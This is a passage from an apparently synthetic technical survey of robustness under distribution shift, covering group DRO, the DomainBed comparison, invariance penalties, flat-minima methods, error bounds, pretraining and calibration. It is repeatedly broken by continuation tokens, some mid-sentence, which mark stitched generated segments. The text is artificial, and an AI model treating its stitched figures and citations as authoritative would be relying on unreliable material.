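| Strong L2 | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO did not change worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely changed it on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brings no improvement here, although their figures show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds. On that dataset, the network trained without group DRO classified 97.3% of test images correctly but got 40% of its worst group wrong, so the failure was not visible in average accuracy.

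Much stronger regularisation changed the result. The researchers raised the image network's L2 coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for the waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The networks could then no longer fit every example, so the objective determined which errors remained. Training on average loss performed poorly on the rare group, with only 35.7% accuracy on its worst group of waterbird training images. Group DRO reached 97.5% on its own worst group, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. Early stopping had a similar effect.

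These experiments are the clearest case of regularisation being necessary for robustness. They also show how harmful it can be with the wrong objective, since early stopping combined with average loss cut worst-group accuracy on the waterbirds from 60.0% to 6.7%. Sagawa and colleagues put the gains from regularised group DRO at 10 to 40 percentage points, although the rise on CelebA, from 41.1% to 88.3%, is larger. With early stopping, average accuracy was at most about 3 points lower than with plain training. A stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT, the language model used on MultiNLI, so the right form of regularisation depends on the network.

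Models also generalise less well on small groups. With strong L2, accuracy on the smallest waterbird group fell by 15.4 points between training and test, compared with 1.0 point on the largest. The researchers therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and the developer sets $C$. The addition for a group of 56 images is about eight times that for a group of 3,500, so training gives the smaller group more weight.

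### Why the groups have to be known

All of this assumes that somebody has identified the shortcut and labelled it in every training image. A developer who has not noticed that backgrounds matter would have no reason to label them. The uncertainty set also contains new mixtures of the four groups but no new groups, so it gives no guarantee for a waterbird in a car park.

Group DRO with environments as groups is not a substitute for these penalties. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under certain technical conditions, training for the worst environment amounts to training on a weighted average of the environments. In the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so in any mixture of the two it remains a better clue than the digit's shape. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, group DRO with environments as groups scored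 52.0% on the coloured digits, the same as plain training.

Grouping the images by label and colour would work much better. A model that uses only colour gets every image wrong in the groups where colour and label disagree, while a model that uses only shape gets about 75% right in all four groups. This grouping uses the same images, but to choose it, the developer has to know that colour is the problem.

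The number of groups also grows quickly. A pedestrian detector that has to work in five kinds of weather, three kinds of light and four types of road, with and without a pedestrian present, has 120 groups. Some may contain no examples, and group DRO cannot lower the loss on a group without data.

### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for learning from several environments, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, and trained 45,900 networks on it. They compared plain training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, each time holding out one environment for testing.

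Plain training averaged 67.0%, CORAL 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5% when the researchers chose settings using validation images from the training environments. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the settings. On PACS, the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, plain training reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best result they had found in earlier work. They suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain the difference. Some of the gains in earlier papers may have come from comparing a new method with a weak baseline.

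More recent figures show larger differences. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports results on four of the DomainBed datasets: PACS, OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles), TerraIncognita (wildlife photographed at four locations) and DomainNet (objects in six styles). Fishr penalises differences in how the loss gradients vary across environments. SAGM looks for flat minima, and MESSI is the paper's new method.

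| Training | Network | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 30.6% |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 43.8% | 39.2% |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 69.4% | 48.8% | 43.2% |
| Plain | DeiT-S | 86.2% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% |
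| MESSI | DeiT-S | 90.9% | 76.1% | 49.3% | 48.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues followed the DomainBed protocol, which leaves out one environment at a time, holds back 20% of each training environment for validation, and averages over three runs. But they took some of the baseline figures from other publications, so not all of the results come from the same experiments. With the same network, IRM scores 58.2% on OfficeHome in their study and 66.6% in the 2020 comparison, a larger gap than most of those between methods. IRM did not beat plain training on PACS or OfficeHome in either study, but how far it fell short is uncertain.

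The choice of network matters about as much as the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, raised the average accuracy of plain training over the four datasets from 59.8% to 61.9%, the same as SAGM's average with ResNet-50. However, accuracy on TerraIncognita fell by 5 points.

### Too much invariance

MESSI assumes that some useful features are stable in only some environments. Colour and texture, for instance, may help with both photographs and paintings but not with black-and-white sketches. A penalty that forces features to match across all environments would discard colour and texture. MESSI instead divides part of the network into six "experts" and aligns each expert's features mainly across the environments it is used for.

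Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation on PACS, using the same architecture throughout. The model scored 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% with alignment across all environments, and 90.9% with MESSI's selective alignment. Most of MESSI's lead over the plain DeiT-S therefore came from the architecture, and applying the alignment penalty across all environments lowered the score.

The strength of the penalty had an even larger effect. In a series of tests on one PACS split, raising it from zero to 0.01 increased accuracy in the unseen environment from 89.2% to 91.7%. At a strength of 10, accuracy fell to 16.1%, barely better than guessing among the seven classes. At that strength, features from the different environments were almost indistinguishable, but they no longer showed what was in the picture.

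Adding training environments can lower accuracy when a model is penalised for behaving differently across them. In an experiment with rotated and coloured digits, Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of training environments while keeping the total number of images fixed. With the weakest CORAL penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% with nine environments and fell to 69.4% with seventeen. With the strongest penalty, it fell from a peak of 67.7% to 59.8%. Having fewer images per environment may explain part of the decline.

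### Training for flat minima

SAGM belongs to a family of methods that look for a flat minimum, a set of weights where small changes barely raise the loss. These methods do not compare environments. The hope is that a moderate change in the data shifts the loss surface only a little, so that a model at a flat minimum still has a low loss while a model at a sharp one does not.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) builds this into the objective:

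$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\;\hat R(f_{w+\delta}).$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) resembles adversarial training, but the alteration $\delta$ applies to the weights instead of the input. At each step, the training program moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, the worst nearby losses are 0.60 and 0.125, so SAM's objective is lower at the second minimum, although the loss at that minimum is higher.

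SWAD, which Junbum Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021, reaches flat regions of the loss by averaging a model's weights. It collects the weights after every training step, from when the validation loss stops improving until it begins to rise. The average tends to lie nearer the middle of the flat region than any single set of weights.

SAGM extends SAM by also encouraging the gradients of the ordinary loss and the worst nearby loss to point the same way. Training took twice as long, but SAGM had the highest average of the ResNet-50 methods in the table, 61.9% against 59.8% for plain training. It led by 2.6 points on PACS, though with only three runs the uncertainty was about one point for each method.

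However, flatness does not show which features are reliable. In the coloured digits, a model that uses colour could reach a flat minimum and still fail when the colours reverse. Flatness also depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, rescaling the layers can change the sharpness as well as the L2 penalty without changing any output.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

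Defenders of invariance penalties can reply that DomainBed was the wrong test. Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many such benchmarks cannot show whether a method removes harmful shortcuts. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments also tend to be more accurate in the test environment. A harmful shortcut should produce the opposite pattern, as it does in the coloured digits, where plain training was 17 points more accurate than IRM in the training environments but 50 points less accurate in the test environment.

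Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similar doubts. They note that the environment influences the relation between image and label only in the coloured digits. In their other datasets, it changes how the images look but probably not the correct label, since a sketch of a horse still shows a horse. They also question whether anyone who needed to classify cartoons would train only on other kinds of pictures instead of collecting some cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as better tests.

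This objection weakens DomainBed's evidence against the penalties, but it is not evidence in their favour. On the one DomainBed dataset with a harmful shortcut, IRM clearly beat plain training only when the researchers tuned it with images from the test environment. The developer of a safety-critical system would need similar information to choose the penalty's strength.

The difficulty persists with more realistic data. Nguyen and colleagues trained MESSI on wildlife photographs from 243 camera locations and evaluated it with macro F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections and weights every species equally. MESSI scored 51.1 on new images from those cameras and 33.2 on images from cameras not used in training. The closest competing method scored 28.0 on the unfamiliar cameras, so MESSI helped, but most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cameras remained.

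A developer can test for a suspected shortcut more directly. To check whether a model relies on differences between images from portable and fixed scanners, the developer needs X-rays of healthy patients from the portable scanner and of sick patients from the fixed one. A model that relies on those differences will do badly on both. Similar images can also serve as groups in group DRO, but the developer has to keep some of them out of training and tuning so that the test stays independent.

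## What no penalty can learn from the training data

Suppose every X-ray from the portable scanner in a training set shows a sick patient, and every X-ray from the fixed scanner shows a healthy one. A model that relies on visual differences between the scanners then fits the data as well as one that relies on the patient's lungs. A penalty can make training favour one of the two, but that preference comes from the penalty's formula, which the developer chose before training. Whether the preference is right depends on how scanner type and illness are related at the next hospital where the model is used. Theoretical results show how general this limit is and what information would overcome it. Pretraining on large, varied datasets supplies some of that information and has often improved robustness more than penalties have.

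### Many rules fit the same data

Even in a small task, a huge number of rules can fit the training data. Suppose a detector recognises bicycles from five yes-or-no cues: two wheels, a rider, a helmet, a position at the edge of the road and a speed of about 15 kilometres per hour. In training, every bicycle has all five cues and every other object has none, so the data cover only two of the 32 possible combinations. Each of the other 30 could mean a bicycle or not, so $2^{30}$ rules, about a billion, fit the data perfectly. If every way of labelling those 30 combinations were equally likely, each rule would get half of them right on average.

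Real-world data have structure, so some preferences work better than others, but the best one depends on the shift. A squared penalty spreads the weight evenly over the five cues for a bicycle, while a penalty on the number of cues keeps only one, such as the wheels. The resulting models differ on two cases that the training data don't contain. If panniers hide the wheels, the first model still recognises the bicycle from the other four cues, but the second does not. If a bicycle lies in the middle of the road after a crash and the wheels are the only cue left, only the second model recognises it.

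### Models that differ only in their random seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that this ambiguity affects practical systems. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

Underspecification differs from cases where a shortcut improves the ordinary test score. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so the highest-scoring model had to use them, and retraining should produce the same fault. Retraining with an underspecified procedure can produce a different one.

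The researchers used this difference as a test. They trained the same model repeatedly and changed only something that should not matter, such as the random seed, which sets details like the starting weights. They confirmed that the copies did equally well on ordinary test data and then compared them on three types of stress test:

- stratified tests, which measure performance separately on subgroups such as patients with different skin types;
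- shifted tests, which use data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as images with added noise;
- contrastive tests, which change one input and check whether the output changes when it should not.

The copies diverged under stress tests in all four areas studied: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Training already included standard regularisation techniques such as early stopping, but these had not removed the ambiguity. The transformers that classified strings of parentheses were ambiguous in the same way.

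D'Amour and colleagues also conclude that if a reliable model is already among those with the best ordinary score, a developer can select it without losing accuracy. To do so, the developer has to know which behaviour to test for. Disagreement between copies of a model is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence of safety because all the copies may share the same shortcut.

### A bound on error in a new environment

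In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that separates the possible causes of error in a new environment. Let $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ be the share of examples from the training distribution $P$ that a yes-or-no classifier $h$ gets wrong, and $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ its error in the new environment $Q$. For any classifier in a class $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(h) + d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q) + J.$$

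The distance $d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)$ depends on how often two classifiers disagree. For each pair in $\mathcal{H}$, take the difference between their rates of disagreement in $P$ and in $Q$. The distance is the largest such difference. The last term is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of errors that a single classifier can achieve in the two environments:

$$J = \min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(h')+\mathrm{err}_Q(h')\big].$$

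To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $J$. Wherever $h$ is wrong in the new environment, either $h$ disagrees with $h^*$ or $h^*$ is wrong too, so $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ is at most their rate of disagreement in $Q$ plus $\mathrm{err}_Q(h^*)$. Their rate of disagreement in $Q$ is at most the rate in $P$ plus the distance. In $P$, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\mathrm{err}_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

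Suppose a pedestrian detector has an error of 2% in clear weather, the distance between clear weather and fog is 15 points, and the best joint error is 4%. The bound is 21%. A better penalty that halves the error in clear weather lowers the bound only to 20%.

| Term | What can lower it | What the developer needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the training distribution | Regularisation, more data from $P$ | Held-back data from $P$ |
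| Distance | Features that look alike in both environments | Unlabelled inputs from $Q$ |
| Best joint error | Features that have the same meaning in both environments | Labelled examples from $Q$ |

A penalty can also affect the other two terms by restricting the class $\mathcal{H}$. If the penalty excludes every classifier that responds to brightness, a change in brightness no longer adds to the distance. But the best joint error rises if brightness was useful in both environments. CORAL aligns features across the training environments, but the features may still differ in a new one.

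The joint error matters even when inputs look exactly the same, as with the speed-limit sign that has different meanings in Britain and France. If the data contained only this sign, a classifier trained in Britain would have no error there and the distance between British and French inputs would be zero, yet the classifier would be wrong about every French sign. The bound still holds because any rule that is right in one country is wrong in the other, so $J = 1$.

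*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound that measures the change in inputs by total variation distance. Only one of its terms, the error from learning on a limited sample, shrinks as the developer collects more data from $P$. Total variation can reach its maximum even when a film of dirt dims every frame only slightly, and the bound then rules out no error rate. The distance in the first bound is often smaller because it counts only differences that affect the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$.

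These are upper limits, so a high value means only that the available information does not rule out model failure.

### A smaller gap can hide a higher error

A penalty can reduce the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar environments without making the model more accurate in either. For example, a classifier that guesses at random has no gap because it does equally badly in both. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) compares plain training with methods designed for unseen environments. On most problems the specialised methods had a smaller gap, but plain training had higher accuracy in the unseen environment.

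The paper's explanation is that training on the loss and a penalty together can raise the error on the training data by more than the smaller gap offsets. It proposes using the penalty only to choose among solutions that do not raise the training loss. This suits underspecified problems, which have many such solutions. It would not stop a model from using the colour shortcut on the coloured digits, because a model that ignores colour has a higher training loss.

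### How many environments are enough

A developer with data from many cities might hope to learn how cities differ. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, analyse this case on the assumption that all environments, old and new, are random draws from one larger population. With $n$ training environments and $m$ examples from each, the expected loss in a new environment is at most the training loss plus two terms for the complexity of the model and two for sampling error:

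$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ for losses between 0 and 1. With four cities, 10,000 images from each and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 2.04, which is more than the largest possible loss. More images from the same four cities would not reduce the second term, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 1,660 cities. Real models may do much better than the bound, but data from four cities is not enough to prove that they do.

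Li and colleagues conclude that a model needs a stronger penalty if it has to work in new environments than if it will be used only in familiar ones. The developer should choose the penalty's strength by holding out whole environments for validation instead of random images from every environment.

The mean and standard deviation of a model's error across environments give an upper limit on its error in most individual environments. If the error averages 5% across all cities, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this guarantees only that the error is below about 55% in 99% of cities. It guarantees no limit for the remaining 1%.

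*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) sets a goal closer to a safety requirement: the error should stay below a threshold $\tau$ in all but a small share $\gamma$ of environments. The paper assumes that the training environments are random draws from the same population as future ones, that each supplies enough data to estimate the error of every candidate model, and that at least one candidate has an error below $\tau$ by a clear margin in every environment.

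The number of environments needed then depends on the domain shattering dimension $d$, which is the size of the largest set of environments that the class of models can shatter. The class shatters three hospitals, for example, if for each of their eight subsets, including the empty one, some model has an error above $\tau$ in every hospital outside the subset and at least $\alpha$ below $\tau$ in every hospital inside it. If the class shatters the three hospitals, a model's success in two of them does not rule out failure in the third.

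With $n$ training environments, the share of environments where the chosen model exceeds the threshold is at most of order

$$\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A nearly matching lower bound, which applies to a slightly extended family of environments, shows that no algorithm can do much better in general. If $d = 5$ and the developer will accept failure in 1% of environments, the requirement is of the order of 500 environments, before constants and logarithms. If all the environments are similar in the ways that matter to the models, $d$ is only 1.

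The guarantee applies to training for the worst environment. Dwork and colleagues give an example where plain training fails. One model has an error of 30% in every environment, while another has no error in half of the environments and 50% in the rest. Plain training produces the second model because its average error is lower, at 25%. If the error limit is 30%, that model exceeds it in half of the environments.

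*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* shows that the number of training environments any algorithm needs to get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible error grows at least as a power of $1/\epsilon$. The paper attributes the weak results of general-purpose methods on benchmarks such as DomainBed to a shortage of training environments. PACS, for instance, provides only three.

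*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022) compares the error of plain training with the best that any method can guarantee over a whole class of problems. In the settings it covers, no method can guarantee significantly lower error than plain training. A method can still do better on a particular problem if the developer knows something about it, such as which feature is a shortcut.

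### Two claims from September 2026

Zheng (2026) argues in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* that a sufficiently strong penalty can guarantee performance in new environments even with little data. The proposed bound on the gap between training loss and loss in the new environments has two terms. The first shrinks as the penalty grows. The second measures the distance between the training and new environments, and Zheng writes that "there is nothing we can do about this term" without data from the new environments.

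The first part of the theorem is flawed. Its bound depends on how much the average loss can change when the developer replaces one training environment, but the proof uses that number as if it were the change in the total loss. Suppose there are ten environments with ten examples each, and a fair coin toss decides whether each loss is 0 or 1. Replacing an environment changes the average by at most 0.1. The theorem implies that the average has a chance below $10^{-21}$ of exceeding its expected value by 0.05 or more. The true chance is about 18%, the same as that of getting at least 55 heads in 100 tosses.

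A companion preprint, Zheng (2026), *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, claims that each environment needs fewer examples as the number of environments grows, down to a fixed minimum. Its proof assumes that a single model fits the training environments at least as well as a separate model for each, when in fact the separate models fit at least as well as the single one. With equal numbers of British and French speed signs, any single rule is wrong for half of them. Collecting more examples does not change this, yet the claimed bound falls towards zero as examples are added. The preprints therefore do not establish their guarantees. The distance term rests on a separate, sound argument, and no penalty reduces it.

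### When the data reveal only part of the risk

Training data from several environments can show how a model should respond to some changes but not to others. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) work out how much robustness a developer can still achieve in this situation. They assume that the outcome depends linearly on the features, that this relation is the same in every environment, and that environments differ only by shifts added to the features. Hidden causes may affect both the features and the outcome.

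Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from the dose of a drug. In the training data, each extra unit of the drug goes with one extra unit of pressure, because doctors give higher doses to patients with higher pressure. Each unit of the drug might itself lower pressure by one unit, raise it by one unit or have any effect in between. If no hospital in the training data changed its dosing policy, all of these possibilities fit the data.

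Suppose a new hospital raises every dose by 2 units. A model that uses the observed relation predicts that pressure will rise by 2. If the drug actually lowers pressure by 1 for each unit of dose, the prediction is off by 4, which adds 16 to the squared error. A model that ignores the dose is off by at most 2, which adds at most 4. If the dose has a variance of 1, ignoring it also adds 1 to the squared error on familiar patients, for a total of at most 5.

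For a model that expects pressure to rise by $b$ units per dose and a shift of size $s$, the worst-case squared error above the unavoidable noise is

$$(1+|b|)^2 s^2 + (1-b)^2.$$

The best choice is $b = 0.6$ for a shift of 0.5 and $b = 0$ for any shift of 1 or more. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that when shifts in directions that never varied in training are large enough, the best model ignores those directions. Even that model's worst-case error keeps growing with the square of the shift. If the shifts stay in directions that did vary in training, the best achievable worst-case error levels off.

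The term $(1+|b|)^2 s^2$ penalises one particular weight. An ordinary L2 penalty would also shrink the weights on features whose effects the data reveal. To apply the right penalty, the developer has to know which directions did not vary in training, how far inputs may shift along them in operation, and a limit on the drug's possible effect, without which the worst-case error is infinite. The training environments show only which directions did not vary.

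Another test used data on gene activity, where the linear assumptions need not hold. Each of the 28 problems was to predict one gene's activity from that of three others. The training data included cells in which one of the three was switched off, and the test data included a growing share of cells in which a different one of the three was off. As that share grew, existing robust methods fell further behind the new method, which allows for unseen directions.

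### Pretraining adds the missing variety

All of these results assume a fixed training set. A developer can instead start from a model pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, that is, continue training it on data for the task. The pretraining data may include fog, unusual angles and rare objects that the task data lack.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 methods in a study of more than 85,000 models, using six image datasets and three kinds of shift. In the first, a feature such as colour predicted the label in training but not in the test. In the second, some values of the feature were rare in training, and in the third they were absent.

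Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave the most consistent gains when some values were rare. When values were absent, pretraining and a standard set of image alterations were the two most consistent methods. When a feature was a shortcut, pretraining helped consistently, but the best method used a second network to change that feature in the training images. Penalties and other methods for unseen environments helped on some datasets and shifts. Wiles and colleagues found no easy way to tell in advance which method would work best.

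The tests on values absent from training still included at least two other values in the training data. A model tested on red shapes, for example, might have been trained on blue and green ones, so it could learn that colour varies without affecting the shape.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, strengthened the case for pretraining because it works on many image datasets without fine-tuning. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues examined possible reasons for its robustness, including the amount of data, the captions and the training objective. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little. This fits the theoretical results, in which more examples from the same environments cannot replace examples from new ones.

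### Ordinary accuracy as a guide to shifted accuracy

Part of the gain from a better model may come from higher ordinary accuracy. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on one image dataset also tend to have higher accuracy on another, although all of them lose some accuracy on the second. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported a similar correlation for a wider range of distribution shifts.

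Suppose accuracy under a certain shift is typically ten points lower than ordinary accuracy. If a penalty raises ordinary accuracy from 80% to 82% and shifted accuracy from 70% to 72%, the model has improved, but it is no more robust than a typical model with 82% ordinary accuracy. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 78% shifted accuracy is eight points above the typical shifted accuracy for its level. Researchers call this difference effective robustness, and it is high for CLIP without fine-tuning on several versions of ImageNet.

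The correlation gives developers a reason to improve ordinary accuracy, but it has clear exceptions, such as the coloured digits and the copies trained by D'Amour and colleagues. Developers therefore need data from the relevant shift to find out whether the correlation holds there.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Fine-tuning can undo some of what pretraining provides. In 2022 Ananya Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting all of a network's weights, rather than training only a new final layer, can raise accuracy on data like the training set but lower it under distribution shift. Fitting the task's data may change features that matter elsewhere.

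One remedy is a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights $w_0$, in place of the usual penalty on the distance from zero:

$$\min_w\;\hat R(f_w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_0\|_2^2.$$

Suppose the loss for one weight is quadratic, with curvature $h$ and its minimum at $a$. The solution is

$$w = \frac{h a+\lambda w_0}{h+\lambda}.$$

If the task's data do not constrain the weight at all, $h$ is zero and the weight stays at $w_0$, which is based on evidence from other data. Ordinary weight decay would shrink it to zero. In both cases, the penalty determines what the task's data leave open.

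WiSE-FT, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages the weights after fine-tuning instead. If $w_1$ are the fine-tuned weights, the final model uses

$$w = (1-\alpha)w_0 + \alpha w_1,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Take a linear classifier for which a positive score is correct. On an image from the task's data, the pretrained weights give a score of $-0.5$ and the fine-tuned weights give 3. On a shifted image, the scores are 2 and $-1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged model scores 1.25 and 0.5, so it gets both right.

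A deep network is not linear in its weights, so averaging has no such guarantee. It often works when fine-tuning has not moved the weights far, and Wortsman and colleagues reported higher accuracy under shift than with standard fine-tuning, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, one cannot use validation images from the task's own distribution to choose the best $\alpha$ or penalty strength for an unknown shift.

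### What pretraining leaves unresolved

Pretraining weakens the argument against regularisation in one respect. A penalty that keeps a model close to good pretrained weights brings in information from millions of images, so it is no longer an arbitrary preference. Pretrained features can reduce two terms in Ben-David's bound, the distance between environments and the best joint error.

But the developer still needs data from the operating environment to know how large these terms are. Web-scale datasets are too large for anyone to inspect fully, so the developer may not know whether they include a particular combination of weather, road and vehicle. They may also contain the test images or close copies of them, in which case a good test score is weak evidence of how the model will perform on unfamiliar scenes.

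Pretraining data are likely to cover specialised sensors worst. The web has many photographs of pedestrians but far fewer readings from a particular radar or thermal camera. Pretraining data from ordinary cameras also contain shortcuts. If most web images of cyclists show them in daylight, a pretrained model may recognise cyclists partly by the lighting. A penalty that keeps the weights close to that model's would preserve this shortcut along with the useful features.

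## Failures that remain under distribution shift

A regularised model can meet all its development targets and still fail in use. Five kinds of residual failure stand out in experiments and in deployed systems:

- confident errors, because a model's confidence becomes less reliable as conditions change;
- unfamiliar objects that the model forces into a known class;
- rare combinations of conditions that are each familiar;
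- gradual drift, or a change of equipment, software or site;
- errors that persist over many inputs because they share a cause.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of the gap is expected calibration error, as in the mixup experiments by Hu and colleagues. For $n$ predictions in confidence bands $B_1,\dots,B_m$, it is

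$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_j)-\mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big|.$$

Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right. It makes another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 75% right. Both gaps are 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.05. The measure weights overconfidence and underconfidence equally, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous.

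Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, report that earlier studies consistently found that accuracy and calibration worsened as the shift grew, and test whether this still holds for newer image models, using 19 types of corruption at five severities.

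Calibration error rose with each increase in corruption severity for the three older networks. For the three newer ones it fell, even though their accuracy also fell. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary images, and corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancelled. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs, where calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

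Calibration error can fall even when a model makes more mistakes. For example, a model might have an average confidence of 77% on clear images and get 86% right, but in fog have an average confidence of 62% and get 60% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 9 points to 2, while the error rate would rise from 14% to 40%.

Hekler and colleagues suggest that regularisation and data augmentation may have contributed to the underconfidence, but they did not test this. The improvement under shift disappeared when they fine-tuned networks on about 10,000 images of skin lesions and corrupted the test images. Calibration error then rose with classification error for every architecture, old or new. They attribute the difference to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, which the newer networks had for everyday photographs but not for skin lesions.

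### What recalibration can repair

Developers can adjust a model's confidence after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores $z_k$ by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A value of $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a value below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The developer chooses $T$ using held-out data, usually from the training distribution.

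Temperature scaling works well on ordinary images. In the experiments by Hekler and colleagues, it reduced the calibration error of ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, from 0.094 to 0.016. But it could do harm when images were severely corrupted. It raised the calibration error of EVA, another newer network, by 0.018 at the fourth severity level and by 0.034 at the fifth. Three more elaborate methods also worsened EVA's calibration at both levels.

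The fog example shows how this can happen. If the task has two classes, a temperature of about two thirds raises the model's confidence on clear images from 77% to 86%, which matches its accuracy. But it also raises confidence in fog from 62% to 68%, so overconfidence there grows from 2 points to 8, because the correction removes underconfidence that had partly offset the effect of the fog.

More recent tests show similar results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, found that temperature scaling increased calibration error once simulated cloud reached the fourth of five severity levels. The result depends on the measure, since average log loss, which also rewards accuracy, still improved at the fifth level. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a method that adapts the correction to each input. This method had the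 lowest calibration error at every severity among those that do not need examples of shifted data, but its error still rose steadily with severity, as it did for every method in the comparison.

A system that slows down or calls a human when its confidence is low needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) measured calibration error separately for incorrect and correct predictions. This error is the average confidence for incorrect predictions and 100% minus the average confidence for correct ones. Both errors rose as the images became more corrupted, meaning the model became more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones. The model was adapting to the corrupted images during use, so a fixed model might behave differently.

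The most accurate model may not be the best at detecting its own errors. In the satellite study, more accurate models generally separated right answers from wrong ones better on clean images, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Under cloud and sensor noise, the correlation fell as low as −0.53, meaning that more accurate models tended to separate them less well.

*CRS-Bench* (2026) tests image models on retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays, and shows how easily ordinary tests can miss failures under distribution shift. A common score in medical imaging measures only whether a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. Two models still ranked patients well on corrupted skin images, but their calibration error rose by about 0.1. On retinal photographs, another model's calibration error rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. The size of the effect depends on the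 task, since the error on chest X-rays rose by at most 0.038.

### Unknown objects forced into known classes

A classifier's confidence measures how well a class fits an input relative to the other known classes. Suppose an image of a horse gets the scores 4 for car, 1 for bike and 0 for bus. Softmax with $T=1$ gives "car" a probability of 94%. If the scores were −6, −9 and −10, meaning that the image looked like none of the three, "car" would still get 94%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores.

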